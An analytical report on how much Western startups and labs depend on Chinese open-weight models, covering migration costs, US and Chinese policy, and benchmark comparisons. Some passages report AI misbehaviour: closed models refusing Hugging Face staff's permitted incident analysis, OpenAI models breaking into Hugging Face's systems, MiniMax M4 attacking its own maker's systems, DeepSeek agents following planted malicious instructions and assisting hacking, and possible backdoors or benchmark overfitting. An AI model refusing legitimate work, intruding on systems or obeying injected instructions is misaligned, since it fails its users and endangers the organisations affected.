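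The calculation assumes that Chinese models still account for about 80% of startups' open-model use. Menlo's 89% makes that plausible, but it measures spending by larger companies. The number of users may also have grown more slowly than token use, since companies that already used Kimi may have used it much more. On the other hand, startups may have moved faster than the larger companies in Menlo's survey. The Little Tech Association's "nearly half" suggests that a share far above 40% is unlikely, but the figure is too poorly documented to rule that out.

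Roughly 3% to 12% of American businesses that pay for AI use a Chinese model, based on Ramp's figure of 6.1% for companies on model-serving platforms. The low end assumes that half of those companies use a Chinese model and that hardly anyone uses one in other ways. The high end assumes that all of them do, and that as many again download the weights or get a Chinese model elsewhere. Besides these assumptions, the range is uncertain because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business. It would be higher by an unknown amount if it included companies whose only contact with a Chinese model is through a product such as Cursor.

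Both ranges count companies that use a Chinese model at all, so the share that depends on one must be lower. Neither range can be applied directly to Europe, where companies face different rules and may be more likely to choose Mistral. Sinolytics lists Siemens among the companies that have adopted Chinese AI tools, but one large industrial company is almost no evidence about small European firms. A better estimate would require surveying a random sample of small companies on both continents about each model they use and what they would do without it.

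## What users would lose if new Chinese weights stopped coming

If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the models Western users have already downloaded would keep working. Users would lose the improvements they expected from later models. That loss would matter little to a laboratory in the middle of an experiment, but a great deal to a company that promises its customers a better product every few months. Work would stop at once only if a government banned people from using the copies they have. So far, the United States has imposed such a ban only on its own agencies and some contractors.

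### When use becomes dependence

Users depend on Chinese models if they have no adequate replacement at an acceptable cost in the time available. The replacement doesn't have to be a Western open-weight model. For many companies, a closed model is good enough, as is the Chinese model they already have if only the supply of new models ends. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of dependence. A company may send every customer message through Qwen and still be able to replace it in an afternoon, while another may depend on it for a single step because no other model does that step as cheaply.

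Suppose a university group trains a small Qwen3 model and keeps a copy of the original weights on its own disks. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence grants copyright permission irrevocably, so Alibaba can't take the file back. The group depends at most on that file, not on Alibaba's next release. If it had to delete the file, a student starting a project could use Gemma or OLMo instead. But a student four months from finishing a doctorate might have to repeat every experiment on a model that responds differently to training, and wouldn't have time.

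A startup that rents DeepSeek from an American host has no copy of the weights, but it can usually switch models easily, so its dependence on DeepSeek is determined by the price of a replacement. If it spends 3% of its revenue on DeepSeek and the only adequate replacement costs ten times as much, its bill would rise to 30% of revenue, which could wipe out its profit. If the replacement costs twice as much, the bill would be 6% of revenue, which most companies would survive.

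Dependence is harder to judge for a company whose product improves with each new Kimi release. If the releases stopped, its product would work as well as before, but it would fall behind when competitors moved to better models and it couldn't. Cursor looked like such a company when it built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5. But SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, has since bought Cursor, in a deal that a news post on Slashdot put at $60 billion. Cursor now has a source of new models within the same group, which an independent startup would not have.

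### What each user keeps

The supply could end if Chinese companies stop publishing weights, or if the United States blocks new releases, bans companies from hosting them, or forbids the use of existing copies.

| Interruption | Laboratory with saved Qwen weights | Startup renting DeepSeek from a US host | Company that builds on each new Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies stop publishing weights | Keeps its model | Keeps the current model as long as hosts offer it | Keeps its product, loses later improvements |
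| US blocks new releases | Keeps its model | Keeps the current model as long as hosts offer it | Keeps its product, loses later improvements |
| US bans hosting | Keeps its model | Must switch or run the model itself | Keeps its product only if it can run it itself |
| US forbids existing copies | Loses its model | Must switch | Must rebuild on another base model |

In the first two cases, the laboratory's loss would be slow. Trišović found that scientific use of models released in 2023 peaked about 18 months after release, so a group with today's Qwen models could probably publish with them well into 2028. The startup would have less time, because a host will drop an old model when too few customers remain to justify the chips it occupies. The startup could then download the weights and rent its own machines, but that costs a small user far more per token because the machines sit idle much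 of the day.

An American ban on hosting Chinese models would also affect European users, because Hugging Face and most of the large hosts are American companies. A firm in Lyon that rents DeepSeek from one of them would lose that service. It could switch to a European host or download the weights from Alibaba's ModelScope site, unless European governments copied the ban.

A ban on existing copies would be the hardest to enforce, since a model is a file that anyone can copy and rename. Large companies and universities would probably comply anyway, because they have lawyers and auditors and could lose government money. A two-person startup could ignore the rule until an investor or customer asked which model its product used.

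### What a migration costs

The cost of switching depends on what the user has built. For example, a hypothetical ten-person company handles correspondence about insurance claims. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 past claims to extract the facts from each file, and runs it on its own machine. The company then sends those facts and the correspondence to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which drafts the reply. It handles 100,000 messages a month and wants to replace both models with Western ones.

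It first collects perhaps 500 past claims for which it knows the right answer and measures how many the current system gets right. If the system gets 90% right, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so the test will catch a bad replacement but not a slightly worse one. Running all 500 through a model at Kimi's price costs only $15, assuming 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per message. Reading the drafts is the larger expense, because checking the old and new versions at three minutes per draft takes 50 hours.

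Next, the company retrains the extraction model. It can't transfer its fine-tuning, because those changes work only with Qwen's weights, but it can reuse the 20,000 examples if it kept them. Google's Gemma 4 has a 31-billion-parameter version, which is about the same size as the Qwen model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through 50 million tokens of examples needs about nine billion billion operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 300 trillion operations a second would finish a pass in under nine hours. If the chip rents for $4 an hour, ten attempts of three passes each would cost about $1,000.

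Companies would also have to rework their prompts, which they adjust to one model over months, because another model may respond badly to the same wording. The Python opening that helped Qwen with mathematics made Llama worse. Software that passes data between the model and other programs may also expect answers in a particular format. After fixing these problems, a careful company runs the old and new systems side by side for two weeks before it switches, which adds about $1,500 to that month's bill.

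Most of the cost of migration is engineers' time. If two engineers each work on it for four weeks at $100 an hour, their time costs $32,000 out of a total of about $35,000. These wages and hours are rough assumptions, and a company whose clients must approve each new supplier would need longer.

Serving costs may not rise. The extraction model runs on the same machine as before. For the drafts, the company sends a billion input tokens a month and gets back 100 million output tokens.

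| Model that drafts the replies | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $3,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at list price | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at 2.8 times Kimi's cost per task | $8,400 |

The second figure for Opus accounts for the number of tokens it uses. GPT-6.1 Sol might also cost more or less than its list price suggests, so the company would have to measure its own bill. But OpenAI's closed model now has the same list price as Kimi, the best-known Chinese flagship, so the company doesn't depend on Kimi if OpenAI's model drafts acceptable letters and the company's clients allow the data to be sent to OpenAI.

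Companies that use cheaper Chinese models have more to lose. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026) reports that the San Francisco startup Lindy, which makes AI assistants for email and meetings, moved from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 this year. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that the cost of running models fell to a tenth of what it had been, which saved millions of dollars. *Beijing Review*, which published the article, is a Chinese state magazine, but the figures come from Crivello's interview. At that ratio, a company in Lindy's position that now pays $3,000 a month for DeepSeek would pay $30,000 if it had to go back, an increase that would far outweigh the cost of switching.

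The insurance example also doesn't cover products built on a large derivative. In their joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party write that replacing derivatives "can take months of work". That is plausible for a model like Composer 2, because Cursor's engineers couldn't know in advance whether a new base model would respond as well to the same training.

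### The startups' argument

In July 2026, after rumours of a ban followed the release of Kimi K3, the Little Tech Association wrote to the president, the Commerce Department and the White House's science office. The startup founders asked for better American open models and for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. One member, Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle, warned that "there'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die", The Next Web reported.

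They argue that a ban would destroy companies because many startups use Chinese open-weight models, no adequate substitute exists, and closed models cost too much.

The claim about use is sound. Perhaps 20 to 40% of American startups that make AI products use a Chinese model in at least one product. The claim that hundreds of them could close is less certain. If there are 5,000 such startups, then 1,000 to 2,000 of them use a Chinese model. For 200 to close, 10 to 20% of those users would have to be unable to replace it in time. That is possible, but nobody has surveyed startups about it, and most of those that rent a model can test another within days.

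The startups and their critics come closest to agreeing on the lack of a substitute. The House committees, who want far less use of Chinese models, also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Their report came out a month after Meta released Muse Spark Open, so they evidently didn't think that one release was enough. But a company without an open substitute can still use a closed one, and many of these startups used Claude or GPT before DeepSeek.

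However, closed models aren't always adequate, even when users can afford them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that the company's staff first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because requests to analyse an attack resembled requests to prepare one. The staff then used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, because the best model available to them without those restrictions was Chinese. A strong American open-weight model might have worked equally well, so the episode is better evidence of the need for open weights in general than for Chinese ones.

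The startups' argument about price was largely right in July and is somewhat weaker now. Before the switch, Lindy was spending more on Anthropic than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. *Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, reports that GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Since then, some strong closed models have come down to Kimi's price. The gap remains large for companies that process huge volumes of text with cheap models, and they are the most likely to be hurt if new Chinese weights stop coming.

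Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for every kind of ban. A ban on new releases wouldn't put any company out of business immediately, because hosts could keep serving the models they have. Only a sudden ban on hosting or on existing copies would do that. Lindy could presumably return to Claude in that case, keeping its product but losing the cost savings. A startup that based its prices on cheap tokens and has only a few months' cash might not survive. Some companies would probably fail under an abrupt ban, though a year's notice would save many of them. The figure of "hundreds" is a guess by people who stood to lose from a ban.

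The startups could also have argued that closed American models are not a safe alternative. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline on 12 June 2026, the day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A company that replaces a downloaded Chinese model, which nobody can switch off, with a closed American one takes on the risk of a similar shutdown.

### The case for restriction

Critics of Chinese models reply that a useful model can still be a bad thing to build on. A company can't inspect what training put into the weights, even if it runs them on its own servers. Cotton (2026) warns that the weights could contain backdoors and that auditing offers only limited assurance. He also cites research in which the consultancy Booz Allen reported that Chinese models write lower-quality, more vulnerable code when the user is American. An attacker who found a weakness in code written by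 one model might find the same weakness in thousands of products.

Chinese models also have weak safeguards. In August, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The House committees add that anyone can strip the remaining safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This danger is real, but banning American startups from using the models would do little to reduce it, because criminals could still download the same weights. The danger is a better reason to oppose publishing such models than to stop a small company from using one to sort invoices.

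The committees' argument about reliance is stronger. It compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment endangered American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Small users with little money would likewise bear the cost of a late decision on AI models, and derivatives of those models are much harder to trace than radios on a tower.

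The comparison is limited because carriers needed Huawei for spare parts and software updates, while a downloaded model works without its maker's support. Replacing a rented model also requires no physical work on cell towers. The committees estimate that replacing a derivative would take months, whereas removing the telecoms equipment took years. But that estimate covers only one product, and the total would grow with every company that builds on a Chinese model, which is a reason to act early if the country is going to act.

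Beijing could also choose when to stop the releases. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In a June report, CNAS (2026) argued that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if Beijing takes no action. The ability to withhold future models gives China less leverage than control over goods such as medicines, because users keep the models they already have. This leverage is strongest against companies that need each new release, and they would be better off planning a move to another supplier than having to make one suddenly.

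Finally, restrictions might create the missing substitutes. Few customers will pay an American developer for an open-weight model while a better Chinese one is free, and without customers the developer can't pay for the next model. Cotton writes that his proposed ban on Chinese models for government contractors would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". He also wants the government to support an open AI ecosystem directly and to keep advanced chips from China.

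In his letter to the Commerce Secretary, dated a week after the startups', he does not ask for a ban on private use. A contractor ban would guarantee American suppliers a large group of customers without restricting most startups. But contractors could comply by buying closed models, which would do nothing to support open ones. Building a substitute would also take time, and if the rule applied before one existed, small contractors would bear the burden. Setting a date well in advance would encourage investment nearly as much while burdening users less.

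Anthropic and OpenAI have pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, on security grounds, according to The Next Web. Doshi pointed out that Anthropic would also gain customers from a ban. Much of Anthropic's effort has gone into the narrower aim of stopping distillation. In October it reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and responded with technical barriers, such as preventing users from editing the conversation history (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). If Chinese developers rely on distillation as heavily as the House committees believe, such barriers could weaken their next open-weight models even without a ban.

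### The letter from Nvidia and Microsoft

Two days after the startups wrote to Trump, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Y Combinator, published a more general defence of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared training data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted that nobody can recall weights after release, but argued that defenders need open models as much as attackers do.

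This letter doesn't mention China, though supporters of access to Chinese models sometimes count it as theirs. Several signatories sell American open models or the chips that run them, and would be happy to see customers switch from Qwen to a rival of their own. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI. OpenAI could sign it and still support curbs on Chinese models, because the text doesn't rule them out. Anthropic is not on either list.

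The letter is directly relevant to the dispute with China only where it discusses distillation. Its signatories defend the technique as widespread and legitimate, and want the government to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. The government could then punish a company such as Moonshot without restricting users of its models.

### What Washington has done

The federal government has restricted its own use of Chinese models and threatened their developers, but it has not restricted private use. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could "sanction" firms that steal American intellectual property, and the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Chinese companies' access to restricted chips. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said officials had not seriously discussed a blanket ban.

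The "DeepSeek ban" in October's headlines applies to federal civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order dates from 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

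The order can still affect small suppliers because it covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A ten-person company that sells software to a civilian agency may have to take DeepSeek out of it. The wording might also cover a product that uses one of the Llama models DeepSeek distilled from R1. A supplier that doesn't want to maintain separate versions for its government and private customers would probably remove DeepSeek from both.

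Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the order to influence software firms and cloud providers as well. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes an analyst who expects little effect on worldwide adoption because anyone can run the models independently. Both predictions could come true, since a cloud provider with federal contracts has much more to lose than a hobbyist with a graphics card. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the order caused substantive harm.

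An interagency panel approved a broader step, adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the administration had delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any of the open-weight developers over distillation.

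Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would not in itself forbid Americans to download its models, because the list restricts what they send to a company. Z.ai is already on the list, and Nvidia still compressed its GLM-5.2 model and Hugging Face still used it. Financial sanctions of the kind Bessent seemed to have in mind could affect users more, because they usually forbid Americans to do business with the target. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3, so sanctions on Moonshot could force them to drop it. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models require no such agreement.

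The House committees now want to go further. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This list could affect small companies more than the contract rule would, because customers who have never asked about Chinese models would see them named. The contract rule might also cover a university if its work for a federal agency counted as contract work.

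### What Chinese companies are holding back

Beijing may limit the supply before Washington does. In July, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The options went as far as barring public release, according to a CNAS commentary (2026). A little over a week later, however, Xi Jinping promoted cheap, open AI to the rest of the world at a conference in Shanghai.

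These aims conflict less than they appear to. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that the government is moving towards a tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for the most advanced ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive inside China. Open releases help China make up for a shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to optimise for, so Beijing has its own reasons to let most of them continue.

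In October, the Chinese government proposed new export controls on AI. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interpreted the proposal as showing that Beijing could stop the release of open models abroad, but had not decided to. Observers have expected Beijing to do this since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but Webster (2026) noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the open releases had continued.

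Chinese companies have already become more selective about what they release. MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, left some capabilities out of the public version of M4, its new 2.7-trillion-parameter model, and will offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The company had found that M4 could break published encryption schemes and attack MiniMax's own systems. At about the same time, DeepSeek adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax's arrangement closely resembles the tiers that Cheung and Wang described four months earlier.

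When a developer launches a model before releasing its weights, it is also the only seller until the weights come out. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, and users waited a few weeks for the weights of K3.1 Pro this autumn. According to the Atlantic Council, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would release the weights later. A wait of a few weeks hardly affects a laboratory, but it is more of a nuisance for an American company that can't send customers' data to China and whose competitors can.

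Moonshot has also tightened its licence, requiring large hosts to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3. The House committees see this as a shift in the Chinese strategy from winning users to charging them. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot spends heavily on training and doesn't want bigger companies to collect the revenue. Small users are exempt, but they may pay more if hosts pass on the cost.

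### How likely each interruption is

Chinese open-weight releases are unlikely to stop completely by the end of 2027, with perhaps a 5% chance. That would require more than a dozen companies to stop releasing weights together, or Beijing to abandon a policy that its leader endorsed in July. Partial withholding is much more likely. There is probably around a 70% chance that at least one of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai keeps its best model closed or publishes only a reduced version. These figures are judgements, and the final text of the export controls could change them quickly.

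There is perhaps a 10% chance that, over the same period, the United States will block private companies from downloading or hosting new Chinese models in general. The administration has denied planning such a rule, has avoided even the milder step of listing DeepSeek, and would face opposition from much of the technology industry. It may also lack the authority, since Cheung and Wang found no American legal tool for regulating published weights. Action against a single developer is more likely, at roughly 25%, and Moonshot is the obvious target because of the distillation charge. Wider bans on use by federal agencies and contractors are more likely than not.

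A general ban on the private use of existing copies is very unlikely, at 2% or less. It would take something like proof of a deliberate backdoor in a widely used model. In that case many companies would delete the model without waiting for a law, and they would have only days to replace it.

Partial withholding would also affect the three kinds of user unequally. Security reviews focus on the largest and most capable models, so the small Qwen models that laboratories use are the least likely to be withheld. A startup that needs a cheap, competent model would probably keep getting new ones too. The company that waits for each new Kimi model is the most exposed, and the Western substitute it needs is the most expensive kind to build.

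## How close Western open models come in quality

In December 2026 the best Western open-weight model for coding agents, Amazon's Ergo, reached a level that Chinese open models had reached about a month earlier. In October the gap was around three or four months. Among models small enough to run on a laptop, the Chinese ones clearly lead on general tests, but many small users have jobs that models from either side can do. The size of the lead depends heavily on which tests you trust.

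### What comparable quality means

A Western model is comparable to a Chinese one for a given job if it does the job about as well, at about the same cost per task, on hardware the user can get. Its licence must allow the use, and it must handle the languages the job requires. Users who fine-tune also need a version that responds well to further training.

A model with a lower benchmark score can be worth using if it costs less. In mid-October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 39 on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. But it cost $0.84 per task, compared with about $2 for each of the other two (Aleinikov, 2026, *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*). A company would save more than half by using Meta's model for tasks that all three can do. But if Muse Spark Open failed six more tasks in every hundred than the others, and each failure took $20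 of an employee's time to fix, the extra failures would add an average of $1.20 per task, slightly more than the $1.16 saved.

Western models often need less hardware. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 250 gigabytes, which fits on four 80-gigabyte chips, while Kimi K3 needs about twenty such chips. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Fine-tuning a model needs more memory than running it. In *Open models recap*, Florian Brand, who works on open models at the startup Prime Intellect, told Lambert that further training of Kimi K3 would be "super hard" because just loading the weights takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips.

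Licences vary more. Beam is licensed under Apache 2.0. Meta requires products built on Muse Spark Open to display its name, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to it (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Lambert adds that the terms cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether they can safely be used to train another model. Internal research is allowed, but a laboratory that does a lot of distillation would still face less legal uncertainty with Beam or DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models.

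Leaderboards are little help in comparing how well models handle different languages. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current index is designed for this, so a company that answers customers in Polish has to run its own test. Leaderboards also don't show how well a model can be fine-tuned. OpenAI, for instance, released gpt-oss only in instruction-tuned form, which is less convenient for researchers who want to start from a purely pretrained model.

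### Turning a gap into months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models as the time between the dates when each first reached a given score. It uses an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Ergo scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

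Counting back from those releases gives 1 September for Kimi's score and 9 June for Ergo's, 84 days apart. Raschka therefore puts the Chinese and American open leaders about three months apart. But the 84 days are how long closed models took to climb from Ergo's score to Kimi's. They don't measure how long after Chinese open models American ones reached the same level.

The gap between the release of the first open model to match Ergo's score and the release of Ergo itself is shorter, at 27 to 35 days. On 27 October, no open model with released weights scored above 32 on Artificial Analysis's main index, where Ergo scores about 38. The first to match Ergo must have come out between then and 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The same calculation gives longer gaps for the two previous American leaders.

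| American model | Date in 2026 | First Chinese open model at that level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Kimi K3 (late July) or a slightly earlier model | 80 to 124 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | Roughly GLM-5.3 (18 August) | About 79 days |
| Ergo | 1 December | Probably Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November) | 27 to 35 days |

The first two rows are based on how Lambert ranks the models. He ranked Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 (mid-June) but below Kimi K3. He puts Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, at about the level of GLM-5.3.

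The gap shrank from three or four months to one partly through luck. Z.ai and Moonshot released no new flagship weights between August and early November, which gave American developers time to catch up. Moonshot then jumped well past Ergo's level in a single release, and by 3 December, 29 days later, still no American open model had reached 337.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

Brand complained in July that at every release, one side picks benchmarks that put the new open model at the frontier and the other picks benchmarks that put it a year behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how much the choice of tests matters. At launch, it was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. After the firm replaced several of the tests in late October, the gap was 12 points, with Kimi at 46 and Claude at 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

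One purpose of the change was to counter overfitting, in which developers tune a model to well-known tests until its scores overstate what it can do elsewhere. Sixty per cent of the new index comes from tests whose questions or answers are private. Artificial Analysis had already added private tests in September "to prevent gaming", and had dropped a science test on which the best models could no longer improve. But the October version also gives more weight to long agent tasks, on which closed models may be better, so the widening of the gap from 3 points to 12 can't all be attributed to overfitting.

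Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Willison noted that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 45 in mid-October. Two weeks later its score fell to 32 because the tests had got harder.

Chinese developers have been accused of overfitting. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) mentions numerous such complaints about Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.5, although errors in Alibaba's own service may explain some of the odd behaviour. Kimi K3 seems to hold up better in use. Krywko reported that it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own tests, and Brand, who used it for everyday programming, rated it about level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. He found its code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models, but said it missed unusual cases.

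A model with a lower average score can also be better at the one task a user cares about. FrontierCode 2.0, part of the new index, has 132 tasks from real software projects and grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro (25.5%) and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%). V4.1 Flash is 14 points behind Kimi on the whole index, but a company that only wants acceptable code changes might do better with it, and it is cheaper.

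### China's lead since 2024

Lambert and Brand date China's lead in open-model quality to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 passed the best American open model on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Artificial Analysis's index showed the same change at about that time. China kept its lead on both measures through January 2026, when their data end, though its lead in use was larger. They suggest that users of open models mostly pick the best one, so a small advantage in quality can produce a large one in adoption.

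Chinese open models were still ahead of Western ones in late 2026. Lambert wrote in October that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He judged that the two releases cut the gap roughly in half. Muse Spark Open still entered the Artificial Analysis ranking behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and several others, and level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to ifeng's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). Mistral Large 4, the best European model, scored 38, one point below Muse Spark Open.

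Ergo scores about 38 on the new version of the index, roughly eight points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two newer Chinese models, MiniMax-M4 (47) and GLM-5.4 (42), also rank above Ergo, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). That ranking includes models whether or not their weights are public, and MiniMax is withholding some of M4's abilities from the public version. China's best model has fallen further behind the leading closed American model, from 4 points in January to 18 on 8 December.

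The gaps between models are smaller on Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 1488 points, Qwen 3.8 Max at 1484 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1482 for the week of 16 to 22 November. The leader, Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527. A model that trails by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of votes, so Kimi K3 would win about 44% against Gemini. It would also win 51% against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the successor is clearly better on Artificial Analysis's tests. People who judge short conversations apparently notice little of what Moonshot's extra training added. This gives a company that uses models to draft letters a reason not to pay much for the best ones.

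Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. But every American model at that frontier was closed, so the figure doesn't measure how far Western open models are behind Chinese ones.

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the same limitation. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The American models other than gpt-oss were closed, and all seven models are now old.

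CAISI's security results matter more to someone choosing a substitute. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. A company whose agent reads email from strangers would be safer with a model that resists such instructions, but it would have to check that its chosen Western open model does, because CAISI's result comes from other models. DeepSeek's compliance with hacking requests can also be useful to defenders, as Hugging Face found with GLM-5.2.

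### Small models for laptops and academic fine-tuning

According to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026), this Chinese model, which has 4.2 billion parameters, outscores every other open-weight model under 20 billion. The small versions of Gemma, OLMo and Mistral's models must therefore score lower. Another Chinese model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, is second among its closest rivals. On the index that Raschka used, Nanbeige has 281 points and LFM3-1.7B, from the American company Liquid AI, has 229. That 52-point gap is much wider than the 14 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, but the American model is less than half Nanbeige's size.

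Nanbeige leads but takes longer to finish a task, because it writes 121,000 tokens per task on the main index, compared with 84,000 for MiniCPM5. On a laptop that produces 30 tokens a second, a task would take over an hour. Nanbeige also scores only 15 on that index, so it fails most of these demanding tasks. Few people would use a model this small as a general agent. Small models are used for narrow jobs such as sorting messages, usually after fine-tuning, and careful selection of the training examples may then matter more than the starting model's rank.

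Researchers who leave Qwen would lose a few benchmark points, its strong response to reinforcement learning, and the benefit of their experience with it. Lambert said in July that much of the research on language models is now designed around small Qwen models, and that people know how to work with them. He thought Gemma was harder to use for research, partly because its design varies between sizes, so a method that works on one Gemma model may need changes for another.

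OLMo 3, which comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, is better than Qwen for studying contamination because its training data are public, regardless of how it scores. It is a poor replacement for Qwen in a paper whose results must be compared with those of many earlier Qwen papers, but it is useful there as a second model.

### Mid-size models for one or a few chips

Alibaba is also strong in small models. Like the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, its Qwen4 35B A3B fits on a good gaming card and has only 3 billion active parameters. It scores 25 on Artificial Analysis's main index, only 7 points below GLM-5.3, a model for large servers.

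The main Western alternatives are Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Meta's Muse Glimmer (30 billion) and gpt-oss, which comes in two sizes (about 20 and 120 billion). On 1 December, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for a similar range of users. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller one has 3.6 billion active parameters and is the closest match to Qwen4 35B in speed and memory, but it dates from August 2025, which is old for a model of this kind. Someone who switched to it from Qwen4 would very probably notice that it is worse at coding and agent work.

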